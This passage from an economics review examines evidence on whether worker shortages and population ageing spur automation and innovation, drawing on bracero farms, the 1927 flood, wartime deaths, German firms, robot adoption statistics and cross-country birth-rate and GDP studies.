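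|---|---|---|
| Working the soil | 15% | −0.5% |
| Cultivating | 26% | +0.9% |
| Harvesting | 50% | +3.1% |

Only the harvesting figure is clearly different from zero. San reasons that inventions for labour-heavy tasks are more likely to replace workers, so the pattern fits Acemoglu's prediction that scarcity encourages labour-saving technology in particular.

Like Acemoglu and Linn's comparison of drug categories, this comparison of crops is better evidence of where inventors directed their efforts than of how much they invented in total. Patents for the least affected crops hardly changed, so inventors did not just move from crops like tobacco to more affected ones like lettuce. But they may have moved from other industries, and the comparison does not count the inventions they would otherwise have made there.

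The end of the programme is also a favourable case for the view that labour scarcity speeds up innovation, because growers lost workers while the market for American vegetables stayed almost the same size. San points out that guest workers do not have the wider role of permanent immigrants as consumers, citizens and possible inventors. Noah Smith's objection that missing workers are also missing customers therefore hardly applies.

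Even so, the farmers ended up worse off. The price of farmland reflects the profit that buyers expect from it, and San followed land values by county from 1950 to 1982. In the states that had used braceros, land in the counties that grew the most affected crops lost value relative to other counties and did not recover. He concludes that innovation was "not enough to offset the lower labor supply" on these farms. If the shortage had pushed growers into methods that were already more profitable, their land should have gained value.

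In the valley example, land keeps its value because farmers can switch each field to a machine that is already worth using. The fall in land values therefore suggests that many growers had no machine to switch to, or only one that cost more than the labour it replaced. San leaves open whether the new inventions eventually benefited other people, for example through cheaper food.

### The Mississippi flood of 1927

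In the spring of 1927 the Mississippi broke through its flood banks in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles. In the three worst-hit states the water reached 29% of the population. Many of those who lost their homes were Black labourers and sharecroppers (farmers who worked a landowner's fields for part of the crop). *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) describes how white planters controlled the refugee camps and forced Black refugees to work, and how guards beat people who tried to leave. Many families then moved to Chicago and other northern cities.

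Hornbeck and Naidu used census records from 1900 to 1970 to compare flooded counties with unflooded counties in the same state that had been similar before the 1927 flood. The flooded counties' Black populations fell immediately and did not recover. Over the following decades, landowners there farmed with more capital and on a larger scale than those in unflooded counties.

Much of this technology was already available. Tractors cut the labour needed for planting and cultivating cotton by about 30%, yet southern planters hardly used them before the 1930s. One reason was that workers still picked cotton by hand, so planters who kept them all year for the harvest saved little by using tractors in the spring. A machine for one task may therefore be unprofitable while a later task still needs the same workers. Machines took over cotton picking in the South only in the mid-20th century.

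The flood also destroyed animals, buildings and equipment, and planters might have replaced them with modern machinery even if nobody had left. Hornbeck and Naidu think this explanation fits the evidence less well than the loss of workers. They also found no similar change in counties along other large southern rivers that did not flood. This makes it unlikely that riverside counties were about to modernise anyway, but the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of losing workers from that of the other damage.

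Modernisation did not raise the value of land in the flooded counties, which fits with planters having tried hard to keep their workers. Wages had been low partly because laws and the threat of violence made it difficult for workers to leave. Some of the change after 1927 may therefore reflect the weakening of that system, which has no parallel in an ageing country today.

### Factories that gained workers

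If a shortage of workers speeds up automation, a plentiful supply should slow it down. Lewis tested this on American factories in the 1980s and 1990s, when immigration increased the number of workers without a high-school diploma much faster in some cities than in others.

A simple comparison of cities would be misleading if immigrants chose places where factories were hiring people instead of buying machines. New immigrants also tend to settle where earlier immigrants from the same country live. Lewis used these older settlement patterns to predict how many low-skilled workers each city would gain, regardless of its factories' plans.

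*Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis, 2011) found that plants in cities with faster growth in low-skilled labour installed significantly less automation machinery per unit of output. At the start, these plants had reported similar plans to buy machinery as plants elsewhere, so the difference probably arose after the workers came. An earlier version, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique* (Lewis, 2005), used government surveys from 1988 and 1993, each covering about 10,000 plants and asking about 17 technologies, such as robots and automated inspection. It found that raising the supply of less-skilled workers, relative to other workers, by ten percentage points reduced the number of technologies at a typical worker's plant from about six to five and a half. Some plants stopped using technologies they already had.

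These machines replaced the least-skilled workers but worked alongside middle-skilled ones, so a shortage of middle-skilled workers to run and maintain them would have made them less attractive. Lewis (2012) acknowledges in *Immigration and Production Technology*, a review of the field, that his factory study did not test how the machines affected demand for college graduates. The review also concentrates on immigration that changes the mix of skills and largely sets aside the effect of having more workers of every kind, whereas ageing changes both the mix of skills and the total number of workers.

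The kind of worker that machines replace has also changed over time. Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada (2019) applied a similar method to American counties between 1860 and 1930. They found that manufacturers' capital raised the value of low-skilled workers more than that of skilled workers until around 1890, when the pattern reversed. A shortage of low-skilled workers, which encouraged factories to automate in 1990, would therefore have discouraged them from investing in 1870.

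### War deaths in France

The First World War killed 1.3 million French people, including about 15% of men aged 15–45. Farming, which employed 40% of French workers, suffered most. Farm labourers were rarely exempt from service and rarely became officers, who were less exposed, according to lecture slides from the Collège de France's *L’adversité comme levier d’innovation*. About a fifth of farm labourers died, and the farm workforce shrank by at least 14%.

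*Escaping Labor Scarcity* (Bergeaud, Chaniot and Malgouyres, 2025) compared French departments, the country's main administrative districts, that lost different numbers of men. A department's death rate depended partly on its wealth, its distance from the border and the share of its men whom the army called up, and these could also affect invention. The researchers therefore used only the part of each death rate that these factors did not explain.

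Farm wages rose more in departments with more deaths, unlike in the American states that lost braceros. Farmers in those departments also bought more mowers, reapers and seed drills. According to the Collège de France slides, a department whose unexplained deaths were one standard deviation higher produced about two more patents a year per 100,000 people between 1919 and 1936. The difference appeared only after the war, mostly after 1920.

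The increase came almost entirely from labour-saving technologies, such as a potato-planting machine patented in 1920. According to the slides, the researchers classed a patent as labour-saving if it was among the 10% of all patents whose wording was closest to that of farming patents. This measure is rough, because farming patents also cover fertilisers and pest control, which may raise output without replacing workers. It is therefore better evidence that inventors turned towards farming than that they set out to save labour.

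The response also depended on schooling. Bergeaud and colleagues measured education by the share of young men called up by the army in 1901 who had reached a basic level of schooling. In the best-educated quarter of departments, the same excess of deaths had about three times the average effect on patents. Elsewhere, the shortage led to little or no extra invention. Education did not strengthen the response in departments where Catholic schools were most common, perhaps because those schools concentrated on the humanities and theology.

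Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that the deaths led to 6,000 additional patents over 15 years. That is roughly 400 a year, or about 7% of the number French inventors filed annually before the war. They extrapolated the 6,000 from differences between departments, so the true gain was smaller if some inventors moved between departments or if a national shortage of engineers held back invention everywhere.

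The researchers matched patent records with lists of the dead and found that the war also killed about 8,000 people who had patented something between 1900 and 1913, a tenth of the total. The number of patents fell and stayed lower in technologies that had lost more of their inventors. The lecture concludes that, for France as a whole, the effect of scarce farm workers outweighed this loss.

### Britain's lost generation

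The same war seems to have had the opposite effect in Britain. *Human-Capital Shocks and Innovation* (Repetto, Cipullo and colleagues, 2026) linked military deaths in each British parish to patents from 1895 to 1979. Where 10% more men died, the probability that the parish produced any patent fell by 0.09–0.12 percentage points. The fall was three times as large for breakthrough patents.

Fewer new inventors appeared in these parishes, and established inventors became less productive, especially in advanced and technically complex fields. The damage was smaller where inventors moved around, worked with others or lived near other innovators, but these advantages offset only part of the damage.

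The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Britain had far fewer farm workers than France, so its war dead included fewer people whose work a new reaper or seed drill could do. Even in France, the shortage led to more patents mainly where enough educated people survived to respond to it, and the deaths of inventors reduced patents, as they did in Britain.

The British result also comes from comparing parishes, which are much smaller than French departments. A parish that loses its only engineer loses his patents, but when its farms and workshops run short of labour, the person who invents a machine for them probably lives somewhere else. Comparing parishes therefore detects the loss of inventors much better than it detects inventions that the shortage encouraged. French departments are large enough to contain both the farm that needs a machine and the workshop that designs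 it. So the British result is strong evidence that losing potential inventors does lasting damage, but weak evidence about the effect of losing other workers.

### German firms without trainees

Many young Germans learn a trade as paid trainees in a firm. In 2001 two East German states lengthened schooling by a year, which suddenly reduced the number of young people looking for training places. Lipowski (2024) studied this change in *No Teens, No Tech* and found that firms invested less in technology when young workers were scarce.

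Lipowski explains this by the cost of learning. Suppose a worker needs 300 hours to learn to use a new machine, which would save the firm €10,000 over its lifetime after its purchase price but before the cost of training. A trainee produces perhaps €8 an hour, so training one costs the firm €2,400 in lost output. Training an experienced worker who produces €40 an hour costs €12,000. The firm therefore buys the machine only if it has a trainee to learn it. The trainee will also use the new skill for decades, while an older colleague may soon retire.

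The pattern of investment fits this explanation. According to a later summary on Lipowski's *Ongoing Research* page, investment fell most in industries where technology was changing quickly, and firms' machinery was in a worse technical state afterwards. Since the reform affected one year's school-leavers, some firms may only have postponed their purchases until the next trainees arrived. In a country where every generation is smaller than the last, firms could not count on a larger group later.

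Losing experienced workers can have a similar effect. Klemm studies a 2014 German pension reform that unexpectedly allowed long-serving workers to retire up to 29 months earlier. Firms that lost more of these workers invested less, delayed adopting new technology and later had lower revenue. Klemm argues that experienced employees know how production works and help fit new equipment into it. This is consistent with the model of Acemoglu and colleagues in which automation makes older workers more valuable.

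### Which shortages lead to automation

A shortage leads to automation most quickly when a suitable machine is already on sale. Tomato growers only had to buy one, but lettuce growers had to wait for one to be invented and, in the meantime, find other workers, grow something else or leave land empty. If an industry has already shrunk or moved abroad by the time a machine is ready, the machine has fewer buyers at home.

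What work the missing people did matters just as much. In Acemoglu's terms, the same machine can be labour-saving for one group of workers and labour-complementary for another. A robot welder, for example, becomes more valuable when welders are scarce and less valuable when the technicians who program it are scarce. Bracero harvesters and French farm labourers did work that machines could take over, while German trainees and British inventors helped make new technology possible. Ageing reduces the supply of both kinds of worker.

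Employers also automate less if they have easier ways to cope with losing workers. A vegetable grower can switch crops, and a manufacturer can expand a factory abroad. A hospital or care home cannot move its patients, so it has more reason to look for machines, but few machines can wash or lift a frail person. The industries that could automate most easily, such as large-scale manufacturing, can often move production abroad instead.

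### Slow ageing across a whole country

All these studies measure how much more some places, crops or firms changed than others, so they cannot measure an effect that everyone shared. Suppose a shortage of workers led engineers to design ten more harvesters for one region and ten fewer for another. A comparison of the two regions would show a difference of twenty, although the total number designed for the country had not changed.

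A single region can also draw on resources from the rest of the economy. Lewis (2005) assumes that a city can attract as much capital as it needs at the going interest rate, because it is a small part of the national market. He thinks a fixed supply of capital may be more realistic for a large country. When many large countries age at the same time, they compete for the same savings, engineers and machines.

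A sudden loss of workers also forces a firm to reorganise quickly, which slow ageing does not. If a firm loses 15% of its workers in a year, it has about 18% more equipment for each person who remains, and some of it stands idle. If its workforce instead shrinks by 1% a year while a tenth of its machines wear out each year, it can keep the same equipment per worker by replacing nine in every ten worn-out machines, and so become smaller without changing its methods.

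When change is slow, firms and inventors can prepare years ahead, as the drug companies did for the baby boomers. Firms can also ask people approaching retirement to teach their successors, which the German firms could not do when the rules changed without warning. The damage Klemm found is therefore probably larger than the same number of expected retirements would cause.

None of these studies measures the total output of the places that lost workers. The closest measure is land values, which fell in the counties that had relied on braceros and did not rise along the Mississippi. Testing whether automation can offset the effect of a smaller workforce on total GDP requires comparing whole economies, and some of these comparisons use deaths in the Second World War.

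## Robots in ageing countries

The studies of sudden losses of workers cannot show whether slow ageing also leads firms to automate. Researchers can study this question using counts of industrial robots, which are programmable arms that weld, paint, lift or assemble. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, has counted them by country since the early 1990s. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025 and had 5 million in operation.

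The IFR compares countries of different sizes by robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* (2026) gives the newest figures.

| | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 873 |
| Germany | 469 |
| Japan | 452 |
| United States | 323 |
| European Union | 240 |
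| China | 193 |
| World | 152 |

South Korea, Germany and Japan are ageing quickly and rank near the top in robot density, as the hopeful view would predict. But density depends on the number of employees as well as robots, so figures from different years may not be comparable. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put the world average for 2023 at 162 and ranked China third. The average for 2025 is lower, although the IFR calls it a record, and China is now 19th because the IFR uses new official figures for China's factory workforce. IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put South Korea's density for 2024 at 1,220, so the country's apparent fall probably also reflects revised data.

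Ageing also does not explain where firms are buying the most robots now. China installed 354,000 in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The article quotes the IFR's president, who credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026) reports that installations fell by 11% in the European Union, where the population is older. One year's purchases also depend on the business cycle, so a fair test needs many countries and a longer period.

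### How much of the difference ageing explains

*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. It measured ageing by the rise in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21–55. The average OECD country had 45 older people for every 100 in the younger group in 1990, and the UN expected it to have about 76 by 2025, a rise of 31 percentage points. The expected rise was 51 points in Germany and 28 in the United States.

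They included the forecast up to 2025 because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that buys one in 2014 must consider the workers it will have in the mid-2020s. They measured the increase in robots per 1,000 industrial workers and kept the number of workers at its 1990 level, because otherwise a country could appear to automate just by closing factories.

| | Robots per 1,000 industrial workers, 1993 | Robots per 1,000 industrial workers, 2014 |
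|---|---|---|
| Faster-ageing half of countries | 0.87 | 5.05 |
| Slower-ageing half of countries | 0.40 | 1.90 |

A country that aged by 10 points more added about 1.5 more robots per 1,000 workers over the period, after adjustment for region, income, population, schooling and the age structure in 1990. The average country added about 3 per 1,000 workers. Faster ageing accounts for about half the gap in robot adoption between Germany and the United States, or about 80% in an estimate that uses past birth rates and gives more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors.

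Acemoglu and Restrepo also report that ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. This means that predicting each country's robot adoption from its ageing, instead of assuming that every country added the average number of robots, would reduce the sum of the squared errors by about 35%. It doesn't mean that ageing caused 35% of robot purchases, because the figure also reflects other factors that go along with ageing.

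Japan is missing from this comparison because the IFR's figures for it are not comparable over time. Until 2000, the IFR counted some dedicated machinery there as robots.

After accounting for age structure, Acemoglu and Restrepo found no relationship between a country's population growth and its use of robots, so the effect of ageing should not be read as an effect of population decline. If every age group shrank by a tenth, their results would give no reason to expect more robots. This fits Smith's objection that a country losing workers and customers together has no new reason to automate.

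### Why middle-aged workers matter

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, as in the 2026 model of Acemoglu and colleagues, machines compete only with younger workers. Workers aged 21–55 do production tasks, which robots can take over, while older workers do support tasks, such as office work and sales. Robots therefore become more profitable when the younger group shrinks relative to the older one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the workers aged 21–55 "middle-aged", but an earlier version, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), used the term only for people aged 36–55.

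The division is a simplification, but American census data give it some support. The ratio of blue-collar workers to office and service workers falls sharply from about age 50 or 55, as does the share of workers in the industries that later bought the most robots. Other countries show a similar pattern. Education and sex also influence who does factory work, but the age pattern remains after adjusting for both.

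If the explanation is right, ageing should also raise factory wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that manufacturing wages rose relative to other wages in countries and American districts that aged faster, and that blue-collar workers in those districts gained most.

More schooling should have a similar effect, since educated people are less likely to take factory jobs. Among OECD countries, robot adoption rose more where schooling rose more. Women are also less likely to do factory work, but countries where more women took up paid work did not clearly buy more robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo find this puzzling and suggest that women's employment may itself have responded to the decline of manufacturing.

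The explanation also implies that the finding applies only to industry. Ageing countries did not import more laundry machines, vending machines or computers relative to their other imports of equipment and materials. The comparison therefore does not show whether a shortage of nurses or cooks would lead to automation.

### Testing other explanations

Automation could cause ageing, if young people left countries where robots had taken factory jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984 and used only this predicted ageing in their analysis. Robots that factories bought in 2010 could not have affected those birth rates.

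The table shows how many extra robots per 1,000 industrial workers go with 10 points more ageing, calculated from their estimates.

| Adjusted for | Simple comparison | Using past birth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Region, income, population, schooling, age structure in 1990 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Also robots in 1993 and size of manufacturing | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Also changes in schooling and in women's paid work | 1.1 | 1.3 |

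The effect shrinks with more adjustments but does not disappear. Using past birth rates makes the estimate slightly larger, so emigration caused by robots is unlikely to explain the effect.

Industrial mix is a more serious alternative explanation. Car and electronics factories use many robots, and the IFR attributes South Korea's high density to its strength in these industries. A country could have both many car factories and a rapidly ageing population without one causing the other. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the same industry across 58 countries and found that firms in faster-ageing countries still installed more robots.

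The effect also varied between industries, as their model predicts. In chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, where the workforce is relatively young, 10 points more ageing led to 0.25 more robots a year per 1,000 workers. In textiles, where the workforce is older, it led to 0.05 more. The effect was larger in industries where robots can do more of the work, such as metal products. These differences remained when the researchers compared industries only within the same country. They are hard to explain by a subsidy for robots in every industry or a cheap currency that helped all exporters.

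A subsidy aimed at particular industries could explain this pattern. Governments often support car and metal manufacturers, which have many tasks that robots can do, and the study does not measure subsidies. If a government subsidises robots because its population is ageing, ageing is still the cause, but it works through politics as well as wages.

Export-led growth is harder to rule out. South Korea industrialised rapidly from the 1960s, and its birth rate fell sharply over the same period. Industrialisation may have produced both the small generations of later years and the large factories that now use robots. Past birth rates would not solve this problem, because they would also be a result of industrialisation.

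Several checks make this explanation less likely. The result held without South Korea, although some versions of the analysis gave smaller estimates. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 did not predict robot purchases after 1993, though it probably would have if some lasting feature of ageing countries explained both their ageing and their robot purchases. Acemoglu and Restrepo also split the period in 2005 and tested whether each country bought robots faster in the years when it aged faster. This removes any steady national trend, and the estimates remained similar in size, though less precise. Ageing countries also imported more automatic welding machines and computer-controlled machine tools, but did not import more of the manual versions. An export boom should have increased demand for both kinds.

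Comparing places within the United States avoids most differences in national policy. Local data on robots were not available, so the researchers recorded which of 722 commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work, had at least one robot integrator, a firm that installs and maintains robots. About 20% did. Using past birth rates to predict ageing, they found that a 10-point increase in ageing raised the chance of having an integrator by about 6.5 percentage points. A simple comparison without birth rates gave only 1.5 points, which may be too low because workers move to areas where industry is growing and keep those areas young. But the larger figure is right only if birth rates decades earlier affected robot firms through age structure alone.

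Together, these checks make it likely that ageing led industrial firms to buy more robots. The size of the effect is less certain, and the 35% figure does not measure it.

### Higher wages and new machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo find a similar pattern for inventing robots as for buying them. When one country aged by 20 points more than another, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, its robot-related patents rose by about 24% relative to its other patents, and its robot exports about doubled relative to its other exports of equipment and materials. Patents for computers, nanotechnology and medicines did not rise in the same way. The patent result is weaker than the result for robot purchases. When they also adjusted for the size of manufacturing and the total number of patents, the estimate based on birth rates was no longer clearly different from zero in the full sample,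 although it was among OECD countries.

Ageing is only an indirect measure of expensive labour. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) studies wages directly, along with individual firms that invent machinery. The wages that matter to such a firm are those of its customers' workers, who may live in other countries, so the paper combines wage data from 41 countries with information on where each firm sold its products.

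Suppose a machine maker sells 60% of its output in Germany and 40% in the United States, and a competitor does the reverse. If wages for low-skilled workers rise by 5% in Germany only, they rise by an average of 3% for the first firm's customers and 2% for the competitor's. If the two firms are neighbours, with the same taxes and supply of engineers, a difference in their later patents is more likely to come from their customers' wages.

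Hémous and colleagues found that a 1% rise in low-skilled wages led to 2–5% more automation patents, but not to more patents for other machinery. According to idw, a German science news service, innovations such as energy efficiency improvements did not respond to wages either. In the example, the first firm's automation patents would rise by 6–15% and the competitor's by 4–10%. The findings support the view that expensive labour steers invention towards machines that replace workers. Like the studies of drugs and harvesters, they don't show that firms invent more overall.

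In Germany, by contrast, policy made low-paid workers less scarce. The Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 cut benefits for the long-term unemployed and made it easier for firms to hire temporary staff. This pushed more people to accept low-paid work, so employers had less reason to replace them with machines. *Induced Automation* (Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same study, found that innovation in automation fell as a result. Policy can therefore weaken the incentive to automate even in a rapidly ageing country.

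Exporting machines also spreads the effects of ageing to other countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Germany and Japan made over 80% of the robots installed worldwide in 2017 and sold them to more than 50 countries. Comparisons between countries leave out this shared benefit.

### Output and the labour share

An ageing country that adds robots doesn't necessarily recover its lost output. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data on 24 countries, 10 points more ageing was associated with a 1.9% fall in value added per worker between 1995 and 2007, though the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 5%. Value added is an industry's output minus the materials and services it buys from others.

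The differences between industries are clearer. With 10 points more ageing, value added per worker rose by 10–16% more in industries where robots could do many tasks than in industries where they could do few. The paper's model predicts this, because only the first group can respond to the labour shortage with robots. But the gain is relative to the second group, so both groups combined may have gained nothing.

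A rough calculation suggests that robots alone can make up for only a small part of the workers lost to ageing. Suppose a country starts with 45 older people for every 100 aged 21–55, and this ratio rises by 10 points while the adult population stays the same size. The number of people aged 21–55 then falls by about 6.5%. If industry loses workers in the same proportion, it loses 65 of every 1,000 and gains an estimated 1.5 robots. To fill the gap, each robot would have to do the work of more than 40 people. Other automatic machines also help, and firms can keep older workers on or hire more of the remaining younger ones.

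Workers also received a smaller share of what industry produced. Across the 24 countries, 10 points more ageing was associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the labour share of a typical industry between 1995 and 2007. In car making, electronics, machinery and chemicals, the industries best suited to robots, the fall was about 6.5 points larger than in other industries.

### Do robots lower wages?

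Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier *Robots and Jobs* (2020) found that robots reduced wages and employment in American commuting zones. They estimated how many robots each area was likely to receive from the industries its people worked in in 1970 and how quickly those industries had adopted robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. A breakdown by age in the 2021 paper shows that the losses fell mainly on people aged 35–54, with little loss among people over 55 and none among those over 65.

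Smith argues that this contradicts Acemoglu's newer work with Autor and others on birth rates, which Smith reads as depending on automation raising wages. If robots lower wages without raising productivity much, they cannot compensate for ageing. Smith objects to Acemoglu telling the public both that automation will take care of ageing and that it threatens workers. Acemoglu could answer that robots differ from other kinds of automation, but Smith points out that the earlier finding would then matter much less than it seemed to.

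The two claims about wages are compatible. A shortage of workers raises the wage and automation lowers it, so the result depends on whether both happen or only one. The table illustrates this with the 100-task economy from the discussion of the theory, giving the wage as a percentage of its original level.

| Wage | 100 workers | 80 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do 50 tasks | 100 | 112 |
| Machines do 60 tasks | 89 | 100 |

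Automating ten more tasks lowers the wage by about 11% in both columns. The wage falls from 112 to 100, its level before the shortage, if the country has lost a fifth of its workers, and from 100 to 89 if it has lost none. Wages can therefore grow faster in places with low birth rates even if automation lowers them, as long as automation undoes only part of the effect of scarcity.

Acemoglu and Restrepo make a general version of this argument in the 2021 paper. In their model, robots that firms develop in response to a labour shortage can never push wages below their pre-shortage level. If they did, labour would be cheaper than before the shortage, and inventors would have had no reason to develop the extra robots. Workers in a country without a shortage have no such protection. When German engineers improve a robot because German welders are scarce, American factories may buy the cheaper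 or better robot, and American welders may lose their jobs or accept lower pay.

The 2020 study predicts American robot adoption from adoption in European factories, so it mostly captures technology that would have reached an area whether or not workers there were scarce. It is therefore a poor guide to wages in a town where firms buy robots to fill vacancies. The American data suggest that both labour scarcity and advances in technology bring robots to an area. When Acemoglu and Restrepo considered the two factors together, robot integrators were more common both in areas that had aged faster and in areas whose industries were adopting robots abroad.

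In *Study*, an MIT News article about the 2021 paper, Acemoglu suggests that workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea may have fared better than those in the United States because robots there mostly filled in for missing workers, while more American robots displaced people who still had jobs. The explanation is plausible, but these countries also differ from the United States in their unions, training systems and trade. A better test would be whether the same increase in robots lowered wages less in areas with a labour shortage than in areas without one. The paper does not test this. Its closest evidence is that relative factory wages rose in faster-ageing places, which suggests that robots did not fully offset the effect of scarcity on wages there.

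Smith's point about productivity is harder to answer, because a robot that costs almost as much as the worker it replaces adds little to output, wherever a firm installs it. In the economy with 100 tasks, wages return to their original level, but most of the lost output is not recovered. Robots that replace missing workers can therefore prevent a pay cut for those who remain without offsetting the cost of ageing.

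Smith also considers the 2020 study an outlier and says that other research on robots and jobs reaches the opposite conclusion. If that research is right, the contradiction largely disappears and the hopeful view gains support. Robots that raise output enough to keep wages and employment up where workers are plentiful would probably also recover more of the output that ageing countries lose.

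## Falling birth rates and growth since 1950

Testing whether a country recovers the output it loses to ageing requires data on the whole economy, not just robot counts, over several decades, because a fall in births takes about twenty years to reach the workforce. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu and colleagues use data on countries from 1950 to 2020 and on local labour markets in the United States. They conclude that lower birth rates raised GDP per working-age adult by enough to leave total GDP roughly unchanged.

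### Births twenty years earlier

Economic growth partly determines the size of a country's workforce, because people move to countries that are doing well and live longer in them. Using births from twenty years earlier instead avoids most of this problem. Parents in 1950 could hardly have known how their country would grow after 1970, though they may have taken their own income into account.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore relate growth over a period to the birth rate twenty years before the period began:

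g = a + β × b + adjustments

- g is growth in GDP per adult aged 20–70 over the period, in logs.
- b is the birth rate twenty years before the start, in births per 100 people.
- β is the effect of one more birth per 100 people.
- a is the growth common to all countries.

The adjustments always include GDP per working-age adult at the start and the numbers of adults aged 20–45 and 45–70. Starting GDP is included because poorer countries often grow faster by catching up.

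β measures an effect of births only if parents knew nothing about later growth beyond what a researcher could predict from income and population at the start of the period. It is reasonable to assume that parents lacked such foresight. But this assumption does less to rule out bias from a lasting feature of a country, such as honest courts, that lowers births in one decade and raises growth in another.

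A difference of one birth per 100 people is large. The world average fell from 3.78 births per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, and the US rate in 1950 was 1.6 below Mexico's.

### The estimates for countries

The main comparison covers growth in 107 countries between 1970 and 2020, excluding countries with fewer than a million people, tax havens such as Ireland and Singapore, and countries in crisis such as Syria. One fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with 23 log points more GDP per working-age adult in 2020, or 0.46 points of extra growth a year. On that estimate, the difference in 1950 birth rates explains about three quarters of the growth gap between the United States and Mexico.

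A second method splits the fifty years in two, relating growth in 1970–1995 to the birth rate in 1950 and growth in 1995–2020 to the birth rate in 1975. The table gives the gain in GDP per working-age adult, in log points, for one fewer birth per 100 people, with the standard error, a measure of chance variation, in brackets. The true value probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

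| Further adjustment | One 50-year period | Two 25-year periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 (11) | 22 (5) |
| Schooling | 17 (11) | 18 (5) |
| Share of people in towns | 21 (11) | 21 (5) |
| World region | 17 (12) | 15 (6) |
| All three | 4 (12) | 11 (6) |
| Each country's own trend | Not possible | 9 (8) |

Over the single 50-year period, only the first estimate is clearly different from zero, and the effect nearly vanishes with all three adjustments. The estimate fell because countries with low birth rates in 1950 also had more schooling, more towns and better-placed neighbours, which account for most of the gap in growth. Acemoglu and colleagues say that the data cannot support so many adjustments at once, but the standard error hardly changes, from 11 to 12.

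Smith sees this pattern as a warning that if the causes researchers can measure explain so much, the ones they left out may explain the rest. His example is institutions, which Acemoglu has long presented as the main reason some countries are rich.

Other checks give a mixed picture:

- In the 45 countries with birth records going back to 1930, the 50-year effect is much larger, at 60 log points, and is still 42 (20) after all the adjustments. But registration before 1950 was incomplete. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the series back to 1930, high-birth countries also grow differently before the extra workers arrive, which should not happen if births are the cause.
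- If they measure births in logs, so that a fall from 4 to 2 counts the same as a fall from 2 to 1, the 50-year effect is no longer significant. With all the adjustments it changes sign, though it is far too imprecise to mean much.
- They report larger effects when populous countries count for more. But two of the five 50-year estimates in that check, including the one with every adjustment, match the ordinary estimates digit for digit. This looks like a copying error, so the check says nothing about the estimate most in doubt.

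The timing is the best argument for their reading. In data from 1950 onwards, the birth rate has no visible relationship with GDP per working-age adult until the affected generation reaches 20. The effect of one fewer birth then grows to 22 log points after twenty years and 29 after forty. A fixed national advantage would probably have shown up earlier, but one that began to matter around 1970, such as a school system that suited new industries, could still produce the same timing.

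### What happened to total GDP

Over the 50-year period, a birth rate one point lower in 1950 reduced the number of working-age adults in 2020 by about 25 log points, while GDP per working-age adult was 23 log points higher. Total GDP should therefore have been about 2 log points lower, which matches Acemoglu and colleagues' direct estimate.

The standard error of that estimate is 14 log points. The true effect could therefore lie anywhere between a fall of 29 log points and a rise of 25, which includes every outcome that the theories predict:

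| What happens after the workforce falls by 25 log points | Change in total GDP (log points) |
|---|---|
| Capital shrinks in proportion, technology stays the same | −25 |
| Capital and technology both stay the same | −15 |
| Technology and investment make up the whole loss | 0 |

Smith makes this point without the arithmetic. The paper's abstract reports "no negative impact on aggregate GDP", but the 50-year data show only that the researchers could not detect one.

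The two 25-year periods are more informative. Over these periods, one fewer birth is associated with total GDP that is 13 log points higher (standard error 6), or 7 log points higher (standard error 7) after adjusting for world region. Even the lower estimate makes it unlikely that total GDP fell by 9.6 log points, the direct loss from a workforce 16 log points smaller. These estimates are the best evidence of a full offset in total GDP.

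However, Acemoglu and colleagues do not publish an estimate for total GDP with all three adjustments, but their table for GDP per working-age adult gives a rough idea. With all three adjustments, GDP per working-age adult rises by 11 log points over 25 years. If the working-age population falls by about 16 log points over that time, total GDP falls by about 5 log points. With no change in capital or technology, it would have fallen by 9.6. On these figures, technology and investment offset about half the direct loss. The margin of error again includes both no offset and a full offset.

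The comparison of countries leaves out GDP per head, the measure that matters most for living standards. GDP per head probably looked better than the other two measures in this period, because fewer births first mean fewer children to support, and most of the extra pensioners come later.

### Does the productivity gain add up?

A smaller workforce can produce as much as a larger one only if its productivity is higher. Acemoglu and colleagues find that one fewer birth per 100 people was associated with total factor productivity (TFP) 15 log points higher thirty years after that generation started work. They conclude that this gain was large enough to offset the direct loss of 9.6 log points.

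It was more than big enough, which is a problem. With a labour share of 0.6, the change in GDP is

change in TFP + 0.6 × change in labour + 0.4 × change in capital

The first two terms sum to 15 − 9.6 = 5.4 log points. Capital also rose, according to the paper, so total GDP should have risen by more than 5.4 log points instead of staying flat. A separate estimate in the appendix, for 96 countries between 1990 and 2020, is a TFP gain of 24 log points, which would imply that total GDP rose by at least 14 log points.

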